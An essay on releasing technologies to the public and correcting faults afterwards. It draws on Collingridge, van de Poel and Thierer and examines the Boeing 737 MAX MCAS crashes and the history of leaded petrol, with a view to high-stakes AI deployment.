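# Testing technologies on the public and fixing them afterwards: the "real-world prototyping" model and its limits for high-stakes AI

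## What it means to test a technology on the public

In real-world prototyping, the maker of a technology releases it to the public, watches what happens, and corrects the faults afterwards. People then use the corrected version, and new faults emerge. Smartphones were introduced this way. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), an essay that uses the iPhone as its example, remarks that society would have insisted on a decade of trials if Apple had been launching a cancer drug in January 2007, but asked for nothing comparable for a phone. Medicines go through pre-market approval, which bars a product from sale until its maker has shown a regulator evidence of safety.

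The loop works only if all of its parts are present. In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2015), the philosopher Peter Kroes gives two reasons for treating the introduction of a technology as an experiment: close monitoring, without which nobody learns anything, and the power to stop. By this reasoning, a firm that sells a product without monitoring it is not running an experiment, and neither is a regulator that monitors the harm but has no power to intervene.

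Scholars mostly discuss real-world prototyping under other names. Ethicists of technology usually call it a "social experiment", meaning the introduction of a technology when that is the only way to learn its effects, whether or not anyone planned it as research. Some sociologists prefer "real-world experiment". *Prototype Ethics*, a doctoral thesis (Mollen, 2025), lists more terms, including field experiments, generative experiments, living laboratories and test beds. AI developers speak of iterative deployment, by which they mean releasing successive models and using what they learn from each to make the next one safer.

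### How it differs from other kinds of testing

In a laboratory, the investigator decides what system to study and under what conditions, and stays outside that system while it runs. Mollen cites the sociologists Matthias Gross and Wolfgang Krohn for the idea that a laboratory is a special world in which the consequences of a mistake are soon forgotten. Outside the laboratory, the people affected continue to bear them. Mollen's extreme case is the series of French nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara around 1960. Fallout crossed into neighbouring countries, and nomads gathered contaminated scrap from the old sites and smelted it into jewellery and kitchen utensils. When France accepted responsibility in 2010 and offered compensation, many of the people it owed had died or were hard to find.

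A consented trial also involves real people, but they know about it, have agreed to it and may leave. Public release seldom meets any of these conditions. Joh (2025), writing in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that American police departments' algorithmic surveillance tools function as technology experiments on human subjects. The departments try out the tools with public money, few controls and no signed consent from residents. The tools lead officers to stop people and to spend more time in particular neighbourhoods.

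Ordinary product updates are harder to distinguish from tests on the public. Van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) offers the most usable criterion. It counts a technology as experimental when there is little operational experience with it, so that nobody can judge its benefits and risks from its record. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Van de Poel admits that the line is blurred and that a technology can be experimental in one respect and not in another. People have more than fifty years' experience of running nuclear power stations, for example, but almost none of storing their waste for up to 10,000 years. Software is harder still to classify. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a convention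 of "continual beta", in which a program never reaches a finished release and some business models depend on watching users in real time. By van de Poel's criterion, even a small change to the code is a prototype if its effects on people are unknown, while a large one may not be if it repeats something familiar.

Kroes doubts that "experiment" is the right word for this. A new transport or energy technology comes with laws, operators and habits, and its behaviour depends on them as much as on the hardware. The company, the regulator and the users are all part of that arrangement, so nobody stands outside it to set the conditions, hold them steady and call a halt. This matters because much of the reassurance in the word "experiment" comes from imagining someone who can stop it. Van de Poel concedes most of the objection. He writes that engineers, companies, governments, or perhaps society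 as a whole carry out these experiments, and that they learn by trial and error without testing a hypothesis. He still uses the word, but concludes that because there is no experimenter, somebody must assign the jobs of watching, adapting and stopping, which nobody holds by default.

### Where the idea comes from

Van de Poel traces the general idea to the American philosopher John Dewey and the Chicago sociologists of his time. Dewey thought of policies as experiments and of moral principles as hypotheses to try out in new situations. Albion Small, one of the sociologists, observed in 1921 that social scientists, unlike laboratory scientists, mostly have their experiments arranged for them.

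In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper recommended piecemeal social engineering over revolutionary change. Reformers should try a reform in a limited part of society, find the errors and adjust. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist and economist, reached a similar conclusion by studying administration. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he argued that officials have too little information, and too little capacity to process it, for comprehensive planning, and that small steps with correction are usually the best they can do. The argument now appears in AI policy as well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the problems of the most advanced AI systems are among those that people solve piecemeal and never perfectly, because the systems' complexity is more like that of organisms than that of conventional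 software.

In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering itself as social experimentation and asked what engineers therefore owe to the people subjected to it. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer's 1994 article "Society as a Laboratory" dealt mainly with risks that nobody can predict before a technology is released. In 2007, a European expert group complained that governments and firms were enrolling citizens "in experiments which are not called by name".

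The literature contains two conflicting lines of thought. Popper and Lindblom recommended small trials as a better way to govern. Martin and Schinzinger, and Krohn and Weyer, described something already happening to people, often on a large scale, and were uneasy about it. Current arguments about AI divide in the same way. A developer who defends iterative deployment is drawing on the first line. An opinion piece in The Hill draws on the second when it imagines a drug company announcing its belief in "gradual iterative deployment" of a medicine with known safety problems, and predicts that no one would take the statement seriously. Popper's recommendation also included a limit that is easily overlooked when products are released. His trials were to take place in part of a society, and a product that reaches most of a population within months does not meet that condition.

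### Collingridge's dilemma

The usual starting point for thinking about timing is a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology studies, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, other technologies, businesses and habits have grown up around it, so changing it means changing many other things, a state called entrenchment. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes Collingridge's summary of the first half: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

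*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908, a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but it had no way to foresee smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Later governments could see these problems but could change very little quickly.

Collingridge thought that trying to forecast better was hopeless, because people deciding about a new technology do not know all the possible outcomes, let alone their odds. He focused instead on correcting mistakes later. He argued that if mistakes are certain and nobody can predict which ones will occur, people should choose options whose mistakes are easy to correct. He defined a decision as easy to correct if people can discover an error quickly and cheaply, and if the error does only minor harm, which they can undo quickly and at little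 expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but skip the remedies. These include keeping several technical options alive, building systems whose performance does not collapse when something goes wrong, managing entrenchment as it develops, and making experts less dogmatic. Using many small units also leaves more room for manoeuvre than using a few huge ones that depend on specialised and costly infrastructure.

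Croy points out that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody was aware of the problem. The money would also be wasted if the mistakes turned out to be rare or trivial. Croy concludes that Collingridge cannot do without prediction, and that developers should aim only to keep some easily corrected options among those they pursue.

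Collingridge's partial answer, which Croy reports and rejects, is that a person can judge how flexible a system is by examining it, without knowing what will happen to it in use. For deciding whether to release a product, this answer seems stronger than Croy allows, because a maker may have no idea what will go wrong and still know whether it could recall the product. But Croy is right that deciding how much to give up for that ability requires some estimate of how bad the errors might be.

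### The case for learning from release

The simplest argument for real-world prototyping is that some knowledge is not available any other way. Mollen makes this argument for large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Standard tests probe abilities that their designers already know about, and testing a language model alone cannot measure consequences such as job losses. Forecasts tend to focus on thrilling but improbable scenarios. Van de Poel's example is "grey goo", the idea that self-copying nanorobots might consume all the matter on the planet, which drew attention away from the duller problems that nanotechnology did raise. Using a system in a real school or office shows how it performs there, whether a rival does better, and which working rules it needs.

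Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, went further in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that banning risky trials sacrifices safety as well as progress. Societies find out what is safe largely by trying things and seeing what fails, so a society that forbids a trial avoids the harm it might have done but also forgoes any protection it would have led to, while existing dangers continue. Effort is also limited, and in van de Poel's summary, Wildavsky held that attempts to anticipate and prevent particular risks often use up the capacity to cope with unanticipated ones, a capacity he called resilience. This is the strongest general case for the model because it gives cautious regulators a safety reason to allow trials.

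Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, turned the argument into a rule for legislators. Under this rule, which he calls permissionless innovation, the law lets people try new technologies and business models by default, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop them. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) applies the rule to AI. He argues that prior restraint makes it harder for firms to learn from their errors, guards against dangers that never materialise and misses those no one foresaw. He would instead rely on remedies after the event, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

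Thierer makes an exception to his rule for the most extreme precautionary controls, which he says are right when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He puts autonomous weapons in this category, and possibly some police profiling. If the "or" means that irreversibility alone is enough, the exception is wide. But he also requires critics to prove their case with risk analysis that weighs costs against benefits, and the figures for such an analysis do not exist for a technology with no operating record. It is therefore unclear whether his rule or his exception covers an irreversible harm of unknown probability, which is the kind of harm people disagree about most.

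### Where errors cost too much

The precautionary principle addresses that gap by holding that a threat of serious or irreversible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proven the harm. A much-cited version, the Wingspread Statement from a 1998 conference in Wisconsin, called for precautionary measures where an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect has not been fully established scientifically. Thierer describes the principle as a demand that innovators prove their products free of any theoretical harm. Strong versions do put the burden of proof on the maker, but the sentence he quotes from Wingspread requires less, since a cap on numbers, a monitoring duty or a delay would each count as a precautionary measure.

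His better objection is that the principle is vague about how serious a threat must be and how far the measures should go. Wildavsky's point also applies, because holding a technology back carries its own risks and the principle provides no way to compare them with the risks of the technology itself.

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse looked for a workable compromise in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), a study of how American regulators had handled hazards such as toxic chemicals and nuclear reactors. They belong to Lindblom's tradition and accept that people learn by trial and error, but they limit it where a single error could do great harm. In those cases, they argue, regulators can keep errors small and still learn from them. Regulators should start with protective measures stricter than the known facts require, test deliberately instead of waiting for accidents, and relax or tighten the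 rules as results come in.

The approach assumes that precautions can keep the first errors tolerably small. Some writers argue that this does not hold for advanced AI, because certain errors would leave no chance to try again.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

If releasing a technology amounts to an experiment on people, the obvious first requirement to borrow from medical ethics is informed consent. Martin and Schinzinger proposed it for engineering. Van de Poel thinks it is unworkable there, for reasons that depend on the kind of risk. The risk from nanoparticles in a sunscreen falls largely on the person who uses it, who can decline, but an explosion at a chemical plant endangers everyone nearby. Seeking consent from all the neighbours would require identifying every one of them, and any one could then veto the plant however much the others stood to gain. Informed consent also requires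 information, and some of the information about an experimental technology does not exist yet.

Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group might consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure. Van de Poel asks how such a group would decide. If the decision must be unanimous, any one member still has a veto, and if a majority is enough, the outvoted minority has not consented.

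He therefore started from the principles on which consent is based. He took the articles of three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule) and sorted them under the four standard principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and ensuring justice. He then rewrote the resulting duties as sixteen conditions for cases in which nobody can list the participants or the risks.

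Conditions 1 to 7 limit harm. Developers should exhaust other reasonable ways of learning, such as laboratory and field tests, before testing on the public (1). Somebody must monitor the effects while protecting privacy (2), and must be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment (3). Developers should contain risks as far as is reasonable (4), scale up deliberately, so that early errors stay small and are easier to learn from (5), keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in (6), and run no experiment that weakens society's resilience (7). Conditions 5, 6 and 7 turn ideas from Popper, Collingridge and Wildavsky, respectively, into duties.

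Condition 8 is that it must be reasonable to expect some social benefit. Medical codes require the benefits to outweigh the risks, but Van de Poel deliberately does not, because nobody can know enough about an experimental technology to weigh the two. Condition 9 requires a clear division of responsibility for setting up, running, monitoring, evaluating, adapting and stopping the experiment. This is his practical response to the lack of an experimenter.

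Conditions 10 to 13 stand in for individual consent. The people affected should know about the experiment (10), a body with democratic legitimacy should approve it (11), and the people affected should be able to influence it (12) and withdraw from it (13). He adds the last two partly because collective approval alone could let a majority sacrifice a few people for the general good.

Conditions 14 to 16 cover justice and remedy. Vulnerable people should be excluded from the experiment, receive extra protection, or stand to benefit particularly from the technology (14). Hazards and benefits should be distributed fairly (15). Any harm should be reversible, and where that is impossible, victims should receive compensation (16).

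Van de Poel treats these conditions as obligations that hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and warns against using them as a checklist. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* questions what is left in practice if any condition can be overridden, and doubts that the makers of the next social network will accept such conditions without a large cultural and political shift. Mollen raises a more fundamental objection. He argues that being unable to identify who is affected rules out many other duties as well as informed consent. Nobody can offer people the chance to withdraw, compensate them, or check whether they are vulnerable without knowing who they are. This objection applies directly to conditions 13, 14 and 16, which are among the protections van de Poel adds to make up for the loss of consent. The conditions on the release itself, which cover its pace, monitoring and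 the ability to stop it, hold up best.

Another weakness of Condition 16 is that compensation works only if there are survivors to receive it and someone solvent to pay it. It is a far better remedy for a ruined crop than for a large loss of life.

### Six questions for reading the cases

Collingridge's definition of an easily corrected decision and the more robust of van de Poel's conditions yield six questions about any technology that its makers propose to improve by releasing it.

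1. **How soon does harm show?** If a fault appears within days, the maker can act while few people have met it. If it takes twenty years, a whole generation may have met it before anyone starts to look.

2. **Can anyone trace the harm to the technology?** Damage that resembles ordinary illness or bad luck can be widespread and still teach nobody anything. People who do not know that they are part of a test are poorly placed to report its results.

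3. **Can the maker limit exposure?** Staged release, which widens access in steps and makes each step depend on what the previous one showed, is the usual method. It does little for bystanders, who come into contact with the technology without choosing it.

4. **Can the maker withdraw the release?** Entrenchment can make this ruinously expensive. Where other people hold copies of their own, it may be impossible at any price.

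5. **Can anyone repair the damage?** Withdrawal prevents further harm and leaves past harm where it is. Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo after noticing it, even if the technology disappears the next day.

6. **Who has reason to correct it?** A firm may see a fault clearly, be able to fix it, and still lose money by doing so, while the people who suffer from the fault have no say in the design. Assigning responsibility, as condition 9 requires, names the party that ought to act. Whether that party will act depends on what delay costs it, and on who else can force the issue.

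## Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Commercial aviation does well on most of these questions, and its safety record is the best evidence that people can make a dangerous technology safer by studying its failures. In 1959, at the start of the jet age, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures, according to Boeing data reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation. Ten years later the rate was below five. IATA (2026), the international airlines' association, counts one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one per 5.6 million, or about 0.2 per million, between 2021 and 2025.

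Annual figures vary widely. IATA recorded eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 2025, up from seven accidents and 244 deaths in 2024, and two crashes accounted for more than three quarters of the 2025 deaths. Totals also depend on which accidents each source includes. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between the last two decades, while departures rose by 22%. It leaves out Air India flight 171, which crashed in 2025, killing 241 people on board, because an international study group had classed the accident as "unknown or undetermined". Adding it would raise Boeing's total for the latest decade from 31 fatal accidents to 32, so the downward trend would still hold.

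### How a crash becomes a rule

An airliner crash is obvious when it happens. Flight recorders preserve the aircraft's measurements and the crew's conversation, so investigators can often reconstruct the last minutes even when there are no survivors. Under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the state where an accident happens is responsible for investigating it. After the first 737 MAX crash, for example, Indonesia's transport safety committee led the investigation and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) assisted, according to a briefing paper from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). Neither body builds or approves aircraft. Investigators have since used the same method to investigate crashes of automated cars.

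The findings then apply to more than the aircraft that crashed. A regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an airworthiness directive, which is binding on every operator of that model under its authority, and foreign regulators commonly adopt the directive too. The regulator can also ground the whole fleet, as the FAA did with Boeing's 787 in 2013 after two battery fires. Few other industries can change or withdraw every copy of a product so quickly.

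The accident investigation system has gaps. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations, and only 19% in Africa. Studying crashes also accounts for only part of the improvement in safety. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes much of it to the new technology introduced with each generation of aircraft.

Aviation does not rely on correction alone. A regulator must certify an airliner's design before it can carry paying passengers, and accident investigators deal with whatever certification missed. Aviation's record therefore doesn't show that releasing first and fixing later works without pre-market approval. The 737 MAX was certified with a serious fault, which the system for correcting faults then had to deal with.

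### The software that pilots had not heard of

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to a design it had first approved in 1967. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some situations when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

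MCAS took its reading from a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could set it off in normal flight. It could push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. A pilot could counter it with switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. This cycle would continue until the crew cut power to the tail's motor.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. One of Boeing's main goals was to let pilots of the older 737 fly the new one without simulator training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement, on the grounds that unnecessary information might confuse pilots.

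Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots could handle an MCAS failure unprepared. FAA guidance allowed a pilot four seconds to recognise and react to a tail that was moving by itself. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing noted the episode in at least six internal documents, but told the committee it could find no record of having shared it with the FAA. In 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the tail and did not repeat several of the earlier tests.

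A second fault shows that Boeing was already in the habit of putting off corrections on the MAX programme. Every MAX should have had an alert that lit up when its two angle sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020, a delay that would be normal for office software. In the meantime, it continued to deliver aircraft without telling the FAA or its customers about the fault.

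Investigators and lawmakers disagreed about how far the approval process itself was to blame. HSToday reported that the US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), senior Republicans on the House committee also said the FAA had followed its process, but conceded that it had relied on assumptions that needed re-evaluation. The committee's Democratic staff took the same compliance as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

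### The first crash and the directive

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The system for learning from crashes worked quickly at first. Within eight days, investigators had identified false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor, and Boeing had sent a bulletin to airlines. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, warning of a possible "impact with terrain" and referring crews to an existing procedure for switching off the stabilizer motor in the tail.

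Boeing's bulletin described what MCAS would do to the aircraft but did not mention the software. It also failed to warn crews that they might face several alarms at once. Transport Canada's *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) records that Canada was then the only country to require new procedures and additional crew training on top of the FAA's directive.

On 27 November, Boeing officials met the union that represents American Airlines' pilots. The pilots were angry that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". One official denied that a single failure could bring the aircraft down, because Boeing had designed MCAS on the basis that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". But the Lion Air crew could not have been trained on a function they had never heard of. Another remark from the meeting was that a software fix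 would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

### What the FAA calculated

On 3 December 2018, the FAA used a standard procedure, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, to estimate the danger. It concluded that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people, even with the directive in force. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the figure as 15.4. The newspaper and the House committee both assume an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, but the newspaper puts the fleet's lifetime at about 45 years and the committee puts it at 30.

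The figure of 15.4 crashes describes what would happen if nobody ever fixed the fault, though people often cite it as a prediction that the FAA ignored. The agency expected a fix by July 2019, so its decision concerned about seven months of flying by a much smaller fleet. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. A fleet averaging 400 aircraft would fly about 230 aircraft-years by July, so a rough estimate of the chance of a second crash before the fix is between 2% and 3%.

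The same arithmetic might have raised doubts about the estimate. About 240 MAX aircraft were in service when the Lion Air flight crashed. Even if all of them had been flying since the model's first passenger service in May 2017, the estimated rate implied less than a 4% chance of any such crash by then. A single crash can be bad luck, and the FAA expected its directive to reduce the danger, but the estimate was plausible only if the directive worked very well.

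The committee learned from an FAA briefing that the analysis assumed only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If the true figure were ten in 100, the expected number of crashes would presumably be about ten times as high. There was little evidence for the one-in-100 figure. The inspector general later found that the FAA had no hard data on how pilots behave in the cockpit, including how they react when something goes wrong, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. After both accidents, the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds had not allowed for multiple alarms sounding at once. One of the few direct observations was the test pilot's ten-second response time, and the committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about it.

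The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommended changes to the method. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis, so the report's expert panel could not review it with the people responsible, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

### Why a fix in progress was not enough

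The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, but its explanations for doing so were not very consistent. Steve Dickson, who became its administrator in 2019, told a House hearing that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. In later written answers, he said the FAA had known that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and had already determined when it issued the directive that the permanent remedy was a design change. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, gave the committee a more consistent defence. He said that cockpits are designed on the assumption that pilots will intervene, and that the directive was an interim measure until the new software was ready. He also said he was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis.

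Boeing maintained that it had broken no rules. In a letter to the FAA on 30 January 2019, the company said the differences MCAS made did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety", and proposed training that consisted of reading. An internal FAA review, in draft by 8 February, also found no violations. Boeing and the FAA were both checking compliance with the rules, but it was more urgent to establish whether the aircraft was safe to fly that month.

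While the software repair was pending, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, which increased the fleet by more than half, to 387. In a staged release, Boeing would have waited for better evidence before increasing exposure. The rewritten software could not protect passengers until airlines installed it, and until then the only new safeguard was a reminder to crews about a procedure.

On 1 March, the FAA wrote to Boeing that it would evaluate the proposed training, with simulator sessions on 13 March. It doubted that reading alone would be enough. On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had failed and MCAS had again pushed the nose down.

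Regulators in China, Britain, Australia and several other countries grounded the aircraft within two days. The FAA announced on the evening of 12 March that it had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". By its own account, it was waiting for data. According to AVweb, the inspector general's review of emails supports this, showing that the first flight data, which arrived on 11 March, were too coarse to compare with Lion Air's, and that some early information suggested MCAS might not be involved. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed the FAA that the two flights had followed similar paths, and that a part from the wreckage was in the position in which MCAS could operate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

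During these three days, as during the four months before them, the FAA required proof of danger before it would stop the flights. Waiting for better data is reasonable when the wait is harmless, but here the aircraft kept flying. Certification instead requires the maker to show that the aircraft is safe. After Lion Air, the FAA knew that the safety case it had accepted for MCAS was wrong, yet it still required those who wanted to ground the aircraft to prove that it was dangerous.

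The repair took far longer than six weeks. The FAA did not clear the MAX to fly again until November 2020, partly because the grounding led to a much wider review, which uncovered other faults. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that, during this review, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring changes at the FAA, and the agency accepted all 14 recommendations in a 2021 inspector general's report, which it promised to carry out by 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2021). In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland, Oregon, without killing anyone, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours.

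## Leaded petrol and harm that was slow to show

Lead from car exhausts harmed people over years, and the effects looked like ordinary poor health or slow learning. This made the harm harder to recognise than the loss of an airliner, which nobody could mistake for ordinary bad luck. Americans burned leaded petrol for about half a century before their government began to phase it out.

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped engines from "knocking", a fault in how fuel burned that limited their power. The following autumn, officials of the US Public Health Service discussed whether to test it. According to *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), the director of the division that would have done the work opposed testing. He wrote that the tests might take a year and that "the trial of the material under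 ordinary conditions" should show whether it endangered anyone. He preferred to rely on industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked the manufacturers about the health effects, Thomas Midgley, who had led the General Motors research, replied that they had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data.

Sales of leaded petrol began on 1 February 1923. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) reports that about 300 million gallons had been distributed by May 1925.

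The first people to suffer were those who made the concentrated compound. At Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, 49 people worked in the section that made it. In the last week of October 1924, five of them died and 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Workers at a DuPont factory nicknamed it "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men there hallucinated insects. Counts of the dead vary. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, gives seven at Bayway, ten at DuPont and at least two at General Motors' site in Dayton, Ohio, while a speaker at a government conference in 1925 put the total between 11 and 15.

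New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the US Bureau of Mines published preliminary results from animals that had breathed exhaust, and described the danger to the public as remote. General Motors had funded the work, and Ethyl, the company it had set up with its partners to sell the additive, had obtained the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and one of the country's leading authorities on lead, objected that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated, which stopped lead dust from building up.

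### The conference of May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought the two sides together in Washington on 20 May. He had much less power than an aviation regulator, who can ground a fleet. He told the meeting that no federal law let his service control shipments of such a substance, even if it proved harmful (Nriagu, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*).

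Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired to investigate the poisonings, promised on the manufacturers' behalf that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone showed that leaded petrol was an actual danger to the public. Until then, he said, nobody should throw such a useful product "into the discard on the basis of opinions". The principle that use continues until someone demonstrates harm became known as the Kehoe rule.

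M. de M. Touart, whose New York hospital had treated men with suspected tetraethyl lead poisoning, proposed instead that the makers withhold the suspect fuel until they had shown it to be safe. Some of his patients had lead in their stools but no symptoms, so he suspected that other cases had gone unnoticed. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all the country's petrol would scatter some 50,000 tons of lead a year, and he wanted proof of safety before sales resumed. Hamilton pointed out that a factory could control its own conditions, and asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

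The evidence from actual use looked reassuring. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, reported that his staff in Detroit had interviewed 170 men who had handled the fluid or the fuel for an average of 11 months. Nine had been ill, but only one had blamed leaded petrol, and he withdrew the claim under questioning. Vaughan called the results "entirely negative". But Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, doubted that one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a slight case of poisoning from inhaled lead. If he was right, a city could have had many cases without reporting any.

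David Edsall, also of Harvard, thought the meeting had clearly shown a hazard, but he could see no way to measure its size except by examining large numbers of people living where leaded petrol was in general use. A Pennsylvania labour official went further, arguing that a halt in sales would deprive investigators of the people they needed to study. Edsall's point is a real difficulty for anyone who demands complete proof of safety in advance, but it does not mean that the whole country had to be exposed at once or that the seller should do the examining.

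Changing course would also have been fairly easy in 1925. Industry speakers insisted that they had no substitute, but Kovarik shows that General Motors had been studying alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916 and that about two dozen countries used alcohol blends. Standard Oil's Frank Howard privately rated petrol mixed with benzol at least as highly as leaded petrol. He told the conference that benzol caused a dangerous anaemia, but alcohol did not have that drawback.

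### What 252 people could show

The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts and to get their answer by 1 January if possible. The experts' investigators examined 252 people in five groups, according to Rosner and Markowitz. Among drivers, 77 had used leaded petrol over two years and 36 had used ordinary petrol. Among garage and filling-station workers, 57 had worked with leaded petrol and 21 had not. The other 61 people worked in two factories with heavy lead dust and served as a comparison group because their exposure was known to be serious.

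In January 1926, less than eight months after the conference, the committee found "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. Newspapers and industry widely treated this finding as evidence that leaded petrol was safe.

The finding was much narrower. Hardly anyone could have used the fuel for more than two or three years, because it had not existed for longer. The subjects were adults fit enough to hold a job, so the study did not show how the fuel affected children. Doctors had no blood-lead test, according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, and they did not recognise the speckled blood cells they found in many of the men as a warning. Lead also accumulates, mainly in bone, and can build up for years without causing obvious illness. Even a perfectly run study of these 252 people could not have measured the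 effect of breathing a little lead from birth to middle age.

The committee also had a poor estimate of how much lead people would breathe. Kovarik traces the estimate to a laboratory test by Ethyl, in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. From this, one member calculated a very tentative figure of 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre of air. By the 1960s, city air held about one microgram per cubic metre, roughly 50 times as much. Traffic growth presumably explains some of the gap, but the test engine cannot have retained most of the lead indefinitely.

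Howell and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead caused poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", and urged Congress to fund it. In effect, they approved leaded petrol on condition that somebody independent kept monitoring its effects, but the approval would stand even if nobody did.

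### Forty years of the Kehoe rule

Sales resumed in June 1926, and the public money never came. Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, argued that because the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further studies under the Public Health Service's supervision. He then carried out the studies himself. Nriagu reports that the lead industry built and equipped Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university.

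Kehoe did substantial research, in which volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months, sometimes years. He concluded that the body eventually got rid of as much lead as it took in. He argued that lead in the body was natural, and harmless below a threshold. In 1966, he told a Senate committee that he had not found lead poisoning, even in infants, below about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. He counted only illness that a doctor could diagnose as poisoning, which excluded the subtler damage that the 1926 committee had worried about.

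More than 30 years after the controversy, Kehoe remarked in *Tetraethyl Lead* that few people still seemed concerned about it. By then, almost nobody outside his laboratory was investigating it. Meanwhile, the quantities had grown far beyond Aub's 50,000 tons. According to Nriagu, manufacturers used more than 100,000 tons of lead a year to make the additive by the early 1950s, and American petrol contained more than 270,000 tons a year by the early 1970s.

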